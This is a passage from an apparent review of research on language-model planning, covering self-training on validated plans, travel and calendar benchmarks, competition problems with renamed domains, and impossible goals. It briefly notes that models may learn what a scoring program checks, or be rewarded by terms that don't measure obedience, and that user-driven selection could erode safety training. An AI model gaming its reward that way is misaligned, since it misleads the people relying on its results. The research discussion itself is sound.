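B and C get equal scores, so training doesn't push the model to drop either. Q-learning can also learn from paths that another model generated. On a random graph of 100 states, it did clearly better than policy gradient on new pairs when it had step rewards, but got almost nothing right without them. On a graph of the 73 arrangements of four blocks, imitation missed some of the rarer moves, policy gradient learned more of them, and Q-learning learned nearly all. The network had trained on every pair of arrangements, so this last test measured how well it had learned the graph.

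The theory fits the 2026 results in familiar domains, where practice with a validator corrected some of the errors left by imitation. It explains little about new domains. Each state in the graph is a single symbol, so the network memorises a map and never has to work out from preconditions and effects which moves are possible. It would have to learn a new map for each new domain.

### Retraining a model on its own valid plans

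Reinforcement learning can also happen without anyone setting it up. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, attempt 1,000 problems in each of three domains. They used VAL to discard the failures. For each solved problem, they kept the answer with the shortest plan, and they trained the next generation on these answers, including the reasoning before the plan. They repeated this five times, adding each generation's successes to the earlier ones. The table shows how many of the 1,000 problems each generation solved, averaged over three runs.

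| Domain | Original | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 148.6 | 142.0 | 154.0 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 206.6 | 192.3 | 205.6 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 96.6 |

Without the selection, Blocksworld peaked at 84.3 and ended at 79.3, so about three quarters of the gain depended on discarding bad answers. Later generations also found longer plans, up to about 35 steps in Blocksworld, while the original model mostly stopped at 20.

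The model was trained and tested on the same problems, so it may have memorised some of its earlier successes. It can't have done only that, because the fifth generation had trained on answers to 356 Blocksworld problems but solved just 154 in a typical run. The gain may still be modest, however, because earlier generations had together solved more than twice as many problems as the fifth could solve in one attempt. Much of the improvement may come from solving more reliably the problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

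Corrêa and colleagues prove that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, one of the simplest such methods, changes the model in the direction that raises the average reward. For N answers yᵢ to problems xᵢ, with rewards Rᵢ, it estimates that direction as

g = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The term ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the change to the model's weights that makes answer yᵢ more likely. Now let the reward be 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The invalid answers drop out of the sum. If N₊ answers are valid, what remains is

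g = (N₊/N) · [ (1/N₊) Σ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) ], summed over the valid answers only

The part in brackets is the SFT step on the valid answers. With 52 valid answers out of 1,000, the reinforcement-learning step is in the same direction but only 5.2 percent as long.

Answers from earlier generations need a correction. If they make up a share λ of the data, the proof gives each valid answer an effective reward proportional to

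(1 − λ) + λ · π_old(y|x) / π(y|x)

An answer that the current model is much less likely to give than its predecessor was therefore counts for more.

The equivalence is exact for a single step on the answers in question, but the experiment departs from it because each generation starts again from the original model and makes two passes over stored answers. Keeping only the shortest plan also adds a preference for brevity that isn't part of a yes-or-no reward. Unlike the method behind DeepSeek-R1, this one only reinforces right answers and never pushes the model away from wrong ones.

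### When users do the selecting

The experiment used VAL to choose the answers, but Corrêa and colleagues are concerned with ordinary users, who make a similar selection. People tend to post a chatbot's output when it worked, and developers later collect it from the web to train the next model. By the argument above, this selection acts as a reward, though the users don't know they are giving one and nobody has specified it. The researchers worry that this reward could work against a model's safety training.

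This is human feedback in a broad sense, since people's choices determine what the model learns to repeat. It is not RLHF as developers use the term, because it has no reward model to score new answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. However, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are less distinct than their names suggest. OpenAI describes its training of text-davinci-002 on top-rated answers as supervised fine-tuning, but the proof implies that it is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for top-rated answers and 0 for all others.

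How well such feedback could teach planning depends on how often people accept invalid plans. Valmeekam and colleagues found some evidence on this when they gave 48 people a GPT-4 plan as a suggestion for a Blocksworld problem. Three people accepted an invalid plan. If about two thirds of the plans were invalid, as we would expect from GPT-4's test scores, people accepted roughly one in ten of the invalid plans.

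Even checking this careful may not be enough for a weak model. Suppose 5 percent of a model's plans are valid, as with Qwen3 in Blocksworld, and users keep all the valid plans and a tenth of the invalid ones. Only about a third of the plans they keep would be valid. If half the model's plans were valid, 91 percent of the plans they keep would be. Users outside a study also have less reason to check, and they often want something other than a valid plan.

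## Trip and calendar planning in everyday language

People ask chatbots to plan trips and find meeting times more often than to stack blocks. If the chat models of 2023 and 2024 failed at Blocksworld mainly because it was unlike their training data, they should have done better on these everyday requests. Two benchmarks from 2024 include such tasks, and chat models did badly on both. Some of those failures came from search tools or from the scoring, so the scores alone are a poor measure of planning ability.

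### Up to twelve rules for one trip

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 travel requests. Each gives a departure city, a destination, dates and a budget, and the harder ones add preferences such as a cuisine or a type of room. The model has to choose transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions for a trip of three, five or seven days from a database of about four million records.

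A plan passes only if it satisfies every rule that applies. Every request sets a budget, and the hardest ones add three of these four requirements: room type, house rules, cuisine and transport. Eight "commonsense" rules apply to every trip, although the request doesn't state them:

- every flight, hotel and restaurant is in the database
- nothing important is missing, such as a place to sleep
- each day's activities are in that day's city
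- the route between cities makes sense
- no restaurant appears twice
- no attraction appears twice
- the means of transport don't conflict, as flying and driving one's own car would
- each hotel stay is at least as long as that hotel's minimum

Graduate students spent about 12 minutes making a reference plan for each request, and the researchers based the budget on that plan's cost. Every request therefore has a valid plan, but the budget is tight. A model's plan does not have to match the student's.

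GPT-4 Turbo passed 0.6 percent of the 1,000 test requests when it had to look everything up with search tools, and the other four models passed none. GPT-4 Turbo passed 4.4 percent in a simpler version, where the prompt named the cities to visit and supplied the facts. The table shows how often its plans met some of the rules on the easiest requests, which have one traveller and no stated requirement except the budget.

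| Rule | With search tools | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is in the database | 37.4% | 76.4% |
| Nothing important is missing | 53.4% | 94.5% |
| Sensible route between cities | 44.5% | 99.4% |
| Minimum hotel stay | 46.8% | 37.4% |
| Budget | 10.1% | 37.4% |
| All rules | 1.1% | 8.0% |

Poor searching explains much of the trouble in the first three rows. For seven-day trips, GPT-4 Turbo recorded fewer than one flight search on average, while the reference plans needed four. Models also repeated searches with the wrong year and found nothing, because the database covered 2022.

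Budgets and minimum stays remained hard even when the prompt contained all the facts, so those failures are better evidence about planning. Both rules depend on the whole trip. For example, a traveller staying two nights can't use a cheap hotel that requires three.

The order of choices matters less in planning a trip than in Blocksworld, and the main difficulty is satisfying many rules at once. With the facts supplied, GPT-4 Turbo passed 80.6 percent of the individual commonsense checks, but 15.2 percent of its plans passed all eight. That is close to the roughly 18 percent expected if the checks were independent (0.806⁸). Small error rates add up across rules much as they do across steps in a long Blocksworld plan.

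World knowledge also helps more here than in Blocksworld. Xie and colleagues tested a simple program that always chose the cheapest option. It met all the user's stated requirements in 31.8 percent of plans, compared with 23.1 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, but none of the program's plans obeyed all eight commonsense rules.

Some of those rules are debatable, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a plan fails if it repeats a restaurant, though a traveller may be happy to eat at the same place twice. *Planner-R1* (2025) shows a plan by the reasoning model GPT-5 that failed for this reason. Other GPT-5 plans among its examples had faults that any traveller would mind, including invented hotels and a trip that never returned home.

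### Six free slots and one accepted answer

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, removed the search problem by putting all the information in the prompt. Their benchmark has three tasks:

- Trip planning: order 3 to 10 European cities so that the stays, fixed dates and direct flights all fit.
- Meeting planning: see as many friends as possible in one day, allowing for travel between them.
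- Calendar scheduling: find a meeting time for two to seven people.

The prompt includes five solved examples. Software extracts the dates, places and times from the model's answer and counts it as correct only if they all match one reference answer.

One calendar problem asks for a half-hour meeting between Harold and Patrick on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Harold is free all day. Patrick's calendar has five busy periods, which leave these gaps:

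| Gap in Patrick's day | Half-hour meetings that fit |
|---|---|
| 9:30–10:30 | 9:30 and 10:00 |
| 12:00–12:30 | 12:00 |
| 13:30–14:00 | 13:30 |
| 14:30–15:00 | 14:30 |
| 16:30–17:00 | 16:30 |

The request is only to find a time that works, so all six slots are correct, but the reference answer is 9:30. A model that always picked one of the six at random would score 17 percent on problems like this. Zheng and colleagues meant every problem to have one solution, and another of their examples does, because the group asks for its earliest availability. The solved examples may also suggest that the earliest slot is expected. But *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports other calendar problems with several valid answers.

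Trip planning has a different problem, which is an unstated convention for counting days. One request is for a 14-day trip with 5 days in Helsinki, 5 in Barcelona and 6 in Florence, where the traveller meets a friend between days 9 and 14. The only direct flights are between Helsinki and Barcelona and between Barcelona and Florence. The stays add up to 16 days, so the trip fits only if each of the two travel days counts for both cities. The only answer is then Helsinki on days 1 to 5, Barcelona on days 5 to 9 and Florence on days 9 to 14. A careful reader could work out the convention from the total, and the solved examples show it, but not everyone counts days this way.

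The 2024 chat models scored as follows, as percentages.

| Model | Trips | Meetings | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.3 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.1 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.7 | 45.2 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6 | 23.9 | 34.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8 | 39.1 | 48.9 |

No model reached 5 percent on trips with ten cities. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to check and correct their own trip plans, scores fell. In one case, GPT-4 checked the correct Helsinki plan, objected that the stays added up to more than 14 days, and shortened them.

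Zheng and colleagues also read ten of GPT-4o's failed trip plans. Seven used flights that don't exist, and three had the wrong dates. One of the date errors seems to come from the counting convention, because GPT-4o counted each travel day once and turned an 8-day trip into a 10-day one, though that plan still broke the stated limit. Ten plans is a small sample, but it suggests that most of GPT-4o's trip failures were real errors.

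### How far the 2024 scores support the Arizona claim

These results, which researchers outside the Arizona group obtained on different tasks, support the narrower part of the 2024 claim, that chat models of the time could not plan reliably. Unfamiliar subject matter can't fully explain the Blocksworld failures if the same kind of model also includes nonexistent flights in its travel plans.

These two studies give little support to the idea that the models succeed only by retrieval, because neither renamed the cities or the rules to create a counterpart to Mystery Blocksworld. They also don't isolate the effect of RLHF, since neither compared a model before and after it. The 0.6 percent score isn't necessarily stronger evidence of weak planning than the 34 percent in Blocksworld, because failed searches, unstated rules and a tight budget also contributed to it.

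### Natural Plan in 2026

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* includes scores for newer models, both alone and in a system that writes each problem in PDDL and calls a classical planner. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs of 50 problems per task.

| Model | Trips | Meetings | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 5.3 | 85.3 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with a planner | 3.3 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
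| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.4 | 84.4 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a planner | 98.0 | 84.0 | 93.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly all the trips with no tools or solver. GPT-5.4 scored far below the 31 percent that GPT-4 Turbo achieved in 2024, but it is hard to believe that GPT-5.4 is so much worse at planning trips. The researchers inspected the trip problems and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted a travel day only toward the stay in the departure city. GPT-5.4 probably does the same. Adding a planner, which doesn't make search mistakes, did not help, so the errors must come from how the problem was understood or how the answer was marked.

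The grading was also inconsistent. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer agreed with the reference, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 meeting plans three times, the scores differed by up to 12 points. Small differences in the table therefore can't be distinguished from variation in the grading.

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a system called HALO. Like the original system, HALO writes PDDL and runs the Fast Downward planner, but it uses a small trained model instead of a prompted frontier model to choose which repair to try next.

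| Model choosing the repairs | PlanBench | Natural Plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (prompted) | 91.6% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (prompted) | 97.8% | 91.7% |
| HALO | 94.9% | 88.8% |

None of these scores measures a language model planning alone. The four figures for prompted models match the earlier study's averages to the decimal, so they should not count as a second confirmation. For HALO's own figure, Mangannavar and colleagues count a success when the validator accepts the plan as a solution to the PDDL that the system itself wrote. A system that misreads a request can therefore write the wrong problem, solve it correctly and still get credit. HALO's lead over GPT-5-mini on Natural Plan may come partly from this more lenient scoring.

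Travel planning is still difficult when plans must meet a fuller set of wishes. In *TREK* (2026), a test of AI travel agents, GPT-5.6 gave a fully satisfactory plan for 46.2 percent of 533 solvable requests. It correctly refused 97.0 percent of impossible requests, whereas o1-preview had identified only 27 percent of impossible Blocksworld problems. Most of GPT-5.6's failures came from missing something the traveller wanted, either stated or implied. While 86.3 percent of its plans could physically be carried out, only 50.7 percent met all of these wishes.

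### Rewarding attention to constraints

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, used reinforcement learning to make a model pay more attention to constraints. Write x for the full request and x∖C for the same request with its constraints removed. The reward for an answer y is

R(x, y) = V(x, y) + α · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x∖C) )

V is 1 if the plan passes the benchmark's checks and 0 if it doesn't. The KL term measures how much the model's answers change when the constraints are removed. If a user rules out flying and the model would give the same answers without that constraint, the term is zero. The main experiments use α = 0.001.

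The KL term would also reward a model that booked a flight whenever the user ruled out flying, because the term does not measure whether the model obeys the constraint. V therefore has to push the model toward obeying it. With α at 0.01, ten times its usual value, the model scored much lower on Blocksworld than one trained with V alone.

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 45 TravelPlanner requests or 100 Blocksworld problems. They put the travel facts in the prompt, and the models used no search tools or solver. The table gives the percentage of valid plans.

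| Model | TravelPlanner | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 42.4 |
| o1-preview | 10.0 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.2 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-8B as released | 2.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 8.3 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after RL with V alone | 45.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after CARL | 56.1 | 77.2 |

Most of the gain came from rewarding valid plans. CARL's extra term added 11 points on TravelPlanner, or 20 of the 180 test requests, which is only slightly more than chance could produce. The 3-point gain in Blocksworld could easily be due to chance, although CARL also scored higher with several other models.

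SFT did much worse, partly because it tends to generalise poorly. Another reason is that the reference plans contain no reasoning, and each shows only one of many valid trips. Qi and colleagues think the model memorised particular answers instead of learning how to plan.

A Blocksworld score predicts little about travel planning, as the results for o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 show. Their trips met all the user's stated requirements 38 and 42 percent of the time, but followed all eight unstated rules only 15 and 22 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning with V alone raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 8 to 74 percent on the unstated rules and from 28 to 49 percent on the stated requirements. So a good part of what it learned was what the scoring program checks for, which may be why the skill hardly transferred. On TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark with its own rules, the CARL model's pass rate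 was 1.1 percent.

A language model can do much better on TravelPlanner with the help of a solver. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 system that scored 93.3 percent by having GPT-4 use search tools and pass the problem to a solver. GPT-4 could evidently interpret most requests well enough for a solver to use them, at least with prompts tailored to the task, but it had more trouble combining the constraints itself.

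Direct preference optimisation, which developers often use with human preferences, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In a side experiment for CARL, Qi and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on pairs of its own valid and invalid Blocksworld plans, and the model's score rose from 31.2 to 51.4 percent. Learning from preferences can therefore improve planning if the valid plans are the preferred ones.

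They also tested training with rewards that were sometimes wrong. With V alone, flipping 10 percent of the rewards at random lowered the final score from 73.8 to 66.4 percent, and flipping 20 percent lowered it to 50.2 percent. Even with 20 percent flipped, the model did much better than before training. Human raters' mistakes are unlikely to be random, because raters are most often fooled by invalid plans that look plausible. The same error rate could therefore do more harm in RLHF.

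## GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on freshly generated competition problems

People can disagree about what counts as a valid plan for a travel request, and the 600 Blocksworld problems have been public for years. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* avoids both difficulties. Planning researchers Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp generated 360 new problems, gave them to seven language models and three classical planners, and checked the models' plans with VAL. In the 2026 version of their study, Google's reasoning model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners.

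### How the test worked

The researchers generated 45 problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the competition's settings for problem size. They had not yet published the problems, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

Each model received a problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of reminders, for instance that every action must be allowed when it is taken. It had one attempt per problem. It could not use tools, so it could not write and run a search program. Any valid plan counted, however long.

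The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Researchers usually compare language models with the planner LAMA. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu are stronger planners that each won a track of the 2023 competition.

These problems are far larger than PlanBench's, which have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems have between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan LAMA found for one has 1,194 steps. Other domains include lifts with up to 470 passengers and warehouses with up to 78 boxes. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved, first with the usual names and then with every name replaced by a random string.

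| System | Usual names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is small enough that another set of 360 problems could reverse it. The lead also depends on the choice of domains: without Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Together, the three planners would solve at least 253 problems, because different planners do best in different domains. It is safer to conclude that the best language models now perform about as well as a very good planner on problems of this kind. That is still a large improvement on 2024,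 when the best chat model failed more than a third of the five-block puzzles.

The language models needed far more computing power than the planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp note that DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, while each planner ran on a single CPU core and often finished in seconds.

### Where the models lead and where they trail

The totals hide large differences between domains. Each row below is out of 45.

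| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, mind allergies) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (take lift passengers to their floors) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (collect samples, send data) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
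| Sokoban (push boxes onto goals) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |

The models do best in Spanner and Childsnack, where a short routine repeats many times. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners that can each tighten only one nut. This is hard for planners that estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring delete effects, as many do. In that simplified problem a spanner never wears out, so one seems enough for every nut, and the estimate doesn't get worse when the worker walks past the others. A person who has read the rules would pick up enough spanners. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems, while LAMA solved 15.

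Miconic is repetitive too, but the planners solved every problem in it. Delivering one passenger never prevents delivering the next, so finding a plan is easy and the main difficulty is writing it out. The models' failures are probably slips or omissions in very long answers. Still, GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps, while a year earlier o1-preview had rarely managed 28 steps in Blocksworld.

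Large Blocksworld problems also test persistence more than search. Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. The models' success with hundreds of blocks is therefore good evidence that they can carry out a long procedure in text, which reasoning models in early 2025 could not do reliably.

Rovers and Sokoban are harder to reduce to a routine. In Rovers, the planner has to divide many jobs among vehicles. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), an earlier comparison of nine models with Fast Downward, also found that models struggled in domains that required a lot of resource coordination. In Sokoban, the solver has to look ahead because a bad push can make the goal unreachable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. But looking ahead can't be a general weakness of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it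 beat all three planners in Floortile, where a robot can't cross wet paint and can cut itself off from tiles it still has to reach.

### Random names and recognised domains

The argument that chat models plan by approximate retrieval relied on their scores falling nearly to zero when the names changed. GPT-4.1 still shows this pattern, since it solved 20 problems with the original names and none with the new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 successes, while GPT-5 lost about a quarter and DeepSeek-R1 lost two fifths.

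Meaningful names evidently still help. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may have caused it to fail a few problems.

A model can also undo the renaming if it recognises the domain. Google lets users see Gemini's reasoning, so Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp could check for this. They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure and never identified the other four. For instance, it recognised a grid with objects to push as Sokoban, although every word had changed.

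| Domain | Recognised? | Usual names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 |

Gemini lost seven problems in the domains it recognised, falling from 104 to 97, and seven in the others, falling from 141 to 134. If recognition had kept the score up, Gemini should have lost more problems in the domains it did not recognise. Its Transport score rose by four, as did Gemini 3 Pro's in Blocksworld, so a change of a few problems in one domain means little.

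The check would miss a model that draws on what it knows about a domain without naming the domain in its reasoning. All eight domains were public long before these models existed, and replacing names with random strings leaves their structure intact. Still, it is hard to see how Gemini 3.1 Pro could produce 134 valid plans from partly remembered examples when the problems were newly generated and it never identified the domains, so it must be working largely from the stated rules.

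### What the rise says about training

OpenAI's three models solved 0, 20 and 205 problems. GPT-3.5, which solved none, was trained with RLHF, as were its successors. The DeepSeek and Google models also had preference training. Human-feedback training therefore did not prevent later models from planning, but its presence can't explain the improvement.

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement probably comes from its training on problems that require reasoning. The results fit that view, since all five reasoning models solved at least 157 problems and neither chat model solved more than 20. Release dates alone probably don't explain the gap, because DeepSeek-R1 first came out three months before GPT-4.1, although the researchers may have tested an updated R1.

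But size, training data, the reward and the length of the reasoning all changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. The prompt also included an instruction to provide only the plan. A reasoning model still reasons before it answers, but a chat model that follows this instruction has to write its plan straight away. In another study, GPT-4.1 solved 92 percent of four-block problems when it could reason first, so the prompt may explain some of its poor result here.

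*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports maze results for the same models with reasoning switched off and on, which separates the effect of reasoning from everything else that changed. The table shows how many of 100 mazes each model solved.

| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |

Most of GPT-5.5's success on these mazes depends on reasoning before it answers. Without reasoning, it solved almost none of the real test, and more than half of the mazes it did solve belonged to a small diagnostic group. Each row compares a model with itself, so the size, training data and human feedback are the same within a row.

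Training still matters, because it is how a model learns to use the extra text. Several Claude models in the same test solved only 2 to 6 mazes at every level of effort. A model trained to reason may also do unusually badly when it can't reason, so GPT-5.5 without reasoning is not quite a substitute for a chat model. The mazes were also pictures, so a model could fail by misreading one.

The training stages are easier to tell apart in small models. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on four planning domains with added safety rules, such as a required order for stacking certain blocks. The model first learned to imitate solutions to 500 problems per domain, then trained with reinforcement learning on another 500. The reward was based on VAL's validation result and on how far a failed plan got before it went wrong. These are the percentages of 50 test problems solved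 in each domain.

| Domain | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2 | 70 | 88 |
| Ferry | 0 | 86 | 96 |
| Grippers | 2 | 92 | 98 |
| Spanner | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Imitation accounts for most of the gain. Before training, 90 percent of the model's Blocksworld answers were in the wrong format, so part of what it learned was how to format a plan. Reinforcement learning added less, and some of that could come from the extra problems rather than the reward. The tests used the same four domains as the training, so the results don't explain where Gemini's much broader ability came from. No company has published a comparison like this for a frontier model, so we can't tell how much each possible cause contributed to the rise from 0 to 205.

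### Goals that cannot be reached

The competition study covers three of the five tests of robust planning: fresh problems, large problems and new wording. Its domains were not new, and every problem had a solution.

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) included the two missing tests, but only for older chat models. They wrote 50 problems in English, ten of them impossible, and checked the answers against PDDL versions that the models never saw. Two of the five domains were new, one about assigning network traffic to servers and the other about assigning patients to hospital beds. GPT-4o solved 57.5 percent of the solvable problems when it answered directly and 77.5 percent when it reasoned step by step first. The new domains were not consistently harder than the familiar ones.

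The models did much worse on the impossible problems, which they recognised in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 percent) across all models and methods. More than half of the successes with complete plans came from a single problem, in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. o1-preview had also missed most impossible problems, but its prompt never mentioned that a problem might have no solution. The instructions here allowed the answer "unsolvable", so obeying the prompt can't fully explain the failures. The models wrongly declared a solvable problem impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so their correct "unsolvable" answers weren't guesses.

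The same models did worse when they acted one step at a time and any forbidden action ended the attempt. GPT-4o's best score fell to 40 percent. The new setting was no harder in principle, because GPT-4o could have written a full plan first and then carried it out. The models could also check the current state at any time, but did so before only 7 percent of their actions.

We don't know how well Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 would recognise impossible competition problems. GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97 percent of impossible trips in the *TREK* test, which suggests newer models have improved a lot. But a missing flight or too small a budget is usually easier to notice than a state that no sequence of moves can reach.

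### Two planning abilities in smaller models

Recognising an impossible goal means knowing which states are reachable, and that may be a separate skill from applying the rules. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate skills in the results of ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that asks about parts of planning instead of only asking for a plan. It has eight kinds of question, with 130 of each. Some ask which actions are allowed now or what state an action leads to. Others ask which facts can ever become true, or for a landmark, which is a fact that must hold at some point in every valid plan. (LAMA uses landmarks to guide its search.)

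Huang and colleagues tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model has one ability θ, a question has one difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model for RLHF. The version that fitted best, after a penalty for complexity, has two abilities and multiplies their effects:

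P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model's first ability is 2 above what a question demands and its second is 2 below, its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10 percent. If the abilities were added instead, the surplus and shortfall would cancel out and the chance would be 50 percent.

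The first ability mostly concerns single steps: whether an action is allowed, what it changes and whether a given plan works. It improved with model size and longer reasoning. The second, which concerns what is reachable across the whole space of states, stayed almost flat. The hardest questions were about which actions can ever become possible. The models answered 3 percent of these correctly in their own words, but about 66 percent when they could choose from a list.

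Huang and colleagues then tried to change the second ability directly in Qwen3.5-27B. The model normally answered 56.9 percent of the questions about reachable facts correctly. Giving it a verified list of everything reachable raised its score to 70 percent. Asking it to write a program that produced the list lowered its score to 35.4 percent, usually because the program described the problem wrongly. The model answered correctly whenever its program was right.

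The results for the other reachability questions are less clear. The verified list did not improve the landmark score, which went from 53.8 to 52.3 percent, but a general memory aid that was expected to help mainly with single steps raised it to 65.4 percent. So there is good evidence that planning questions draw on more than one ability, but weaker evidence that Huang and colleagues have correctly identified the second.

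They did not test models as large as GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they accept that new abilities could appear at that scale. The competition results suggest that some did. Gemini could hardly have solved 25 Floortile problems without some ability to tell which moves would leave it stuck, although its weaker Sokoban score shows that this ability is limited.

### Other comparisons with specialised programs

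Classical planners look much worse in a later comparison. Fan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 48 Blocksworld problems and 48 Grippers problems, in which robots carry objects between rooms. GPT-5.2 solved all 96, taking an average of about 102 seconds each. The planner OPTIC solved 22 Blocksworld and 31 Grippers problems, and Fast Downward solved 13 and 7.

GPT-5.2's perfect score is impressive, but the planners' scores are a poor guide to what planners can do. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose problems that would strain the planners and stopped them after five minutes, a sixth of the time they had in the competition study. Fast Downward's result in Grippers is especially odd, because carrying objects between rooms is easy if any valid plan will do. It may have been set to search for the shortest plan, which takes far longer than searching for any valid plan. LAMA, which is built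 on Fast Downward, solved 28 of the 45 competition problems in Blocksworld.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp think classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan, because a language model can't guarantee that no shorter plan exists. *LeanPlan* (2026) describes a way to combine the two. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a program that estimates the remaining cost from any state, along with a proof that the estimate is never too high. A planner that searches using such an estimate can guarantee the lowest-cost plan. The model needed about 70 minutes per domain and worked on ten competition domains and three new ones.

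Scheduling satellites is closer to the work that companies pay planning experts to do. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on five kinds of space-mission problem. Each model could use a simulator and write its own code, and had two hours per problem. The table compares the best language model on each task with the best specialised method.

| Task and measure | Specialised method | Language model |
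|---|---|---|
| Sharing antenna time: unmet requests (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Monitoring targets: average hours between visits (lower is better) | 13.65 | 18.83 |
| Photographing regions: area covered | 3% | 11% |
| Photographing targets in 3D: targets completed | 0% | 18% |
| Linking distant ground stations: time connected | 0% | 7% |

The specialised programs won the first two tasks, which reward a thorough search through many combinations. The language models won the other three, though with low scores. A 3D picture requires a satellite to photograph a target twice from suitable angles. The specialised programs evaluated each photograph separately and never completed a pair, while the better models wrote code that searched for pairs.

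The models failed in a different way when linking ground stations. Most looked for one satellite in view of both stations, which the curve of the Earth makes impossible over long distances. When DeepSeek V3.2 found none, it concluded that the task could not be done. Only Kat Coder Pro proposed passing the signal from satellite to satellite. Models rarely gave up wrongly on the English-language planning problems, but those problems included a complete list of the allowed actions.

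Wang and colleagues did not tune most of the specialised methods and gave them about 20 minutes. They also mostly chose smaller, cheaper language models. The low scores in the last three rows are therefore weak evidence of what either approach could achieve with more effort.
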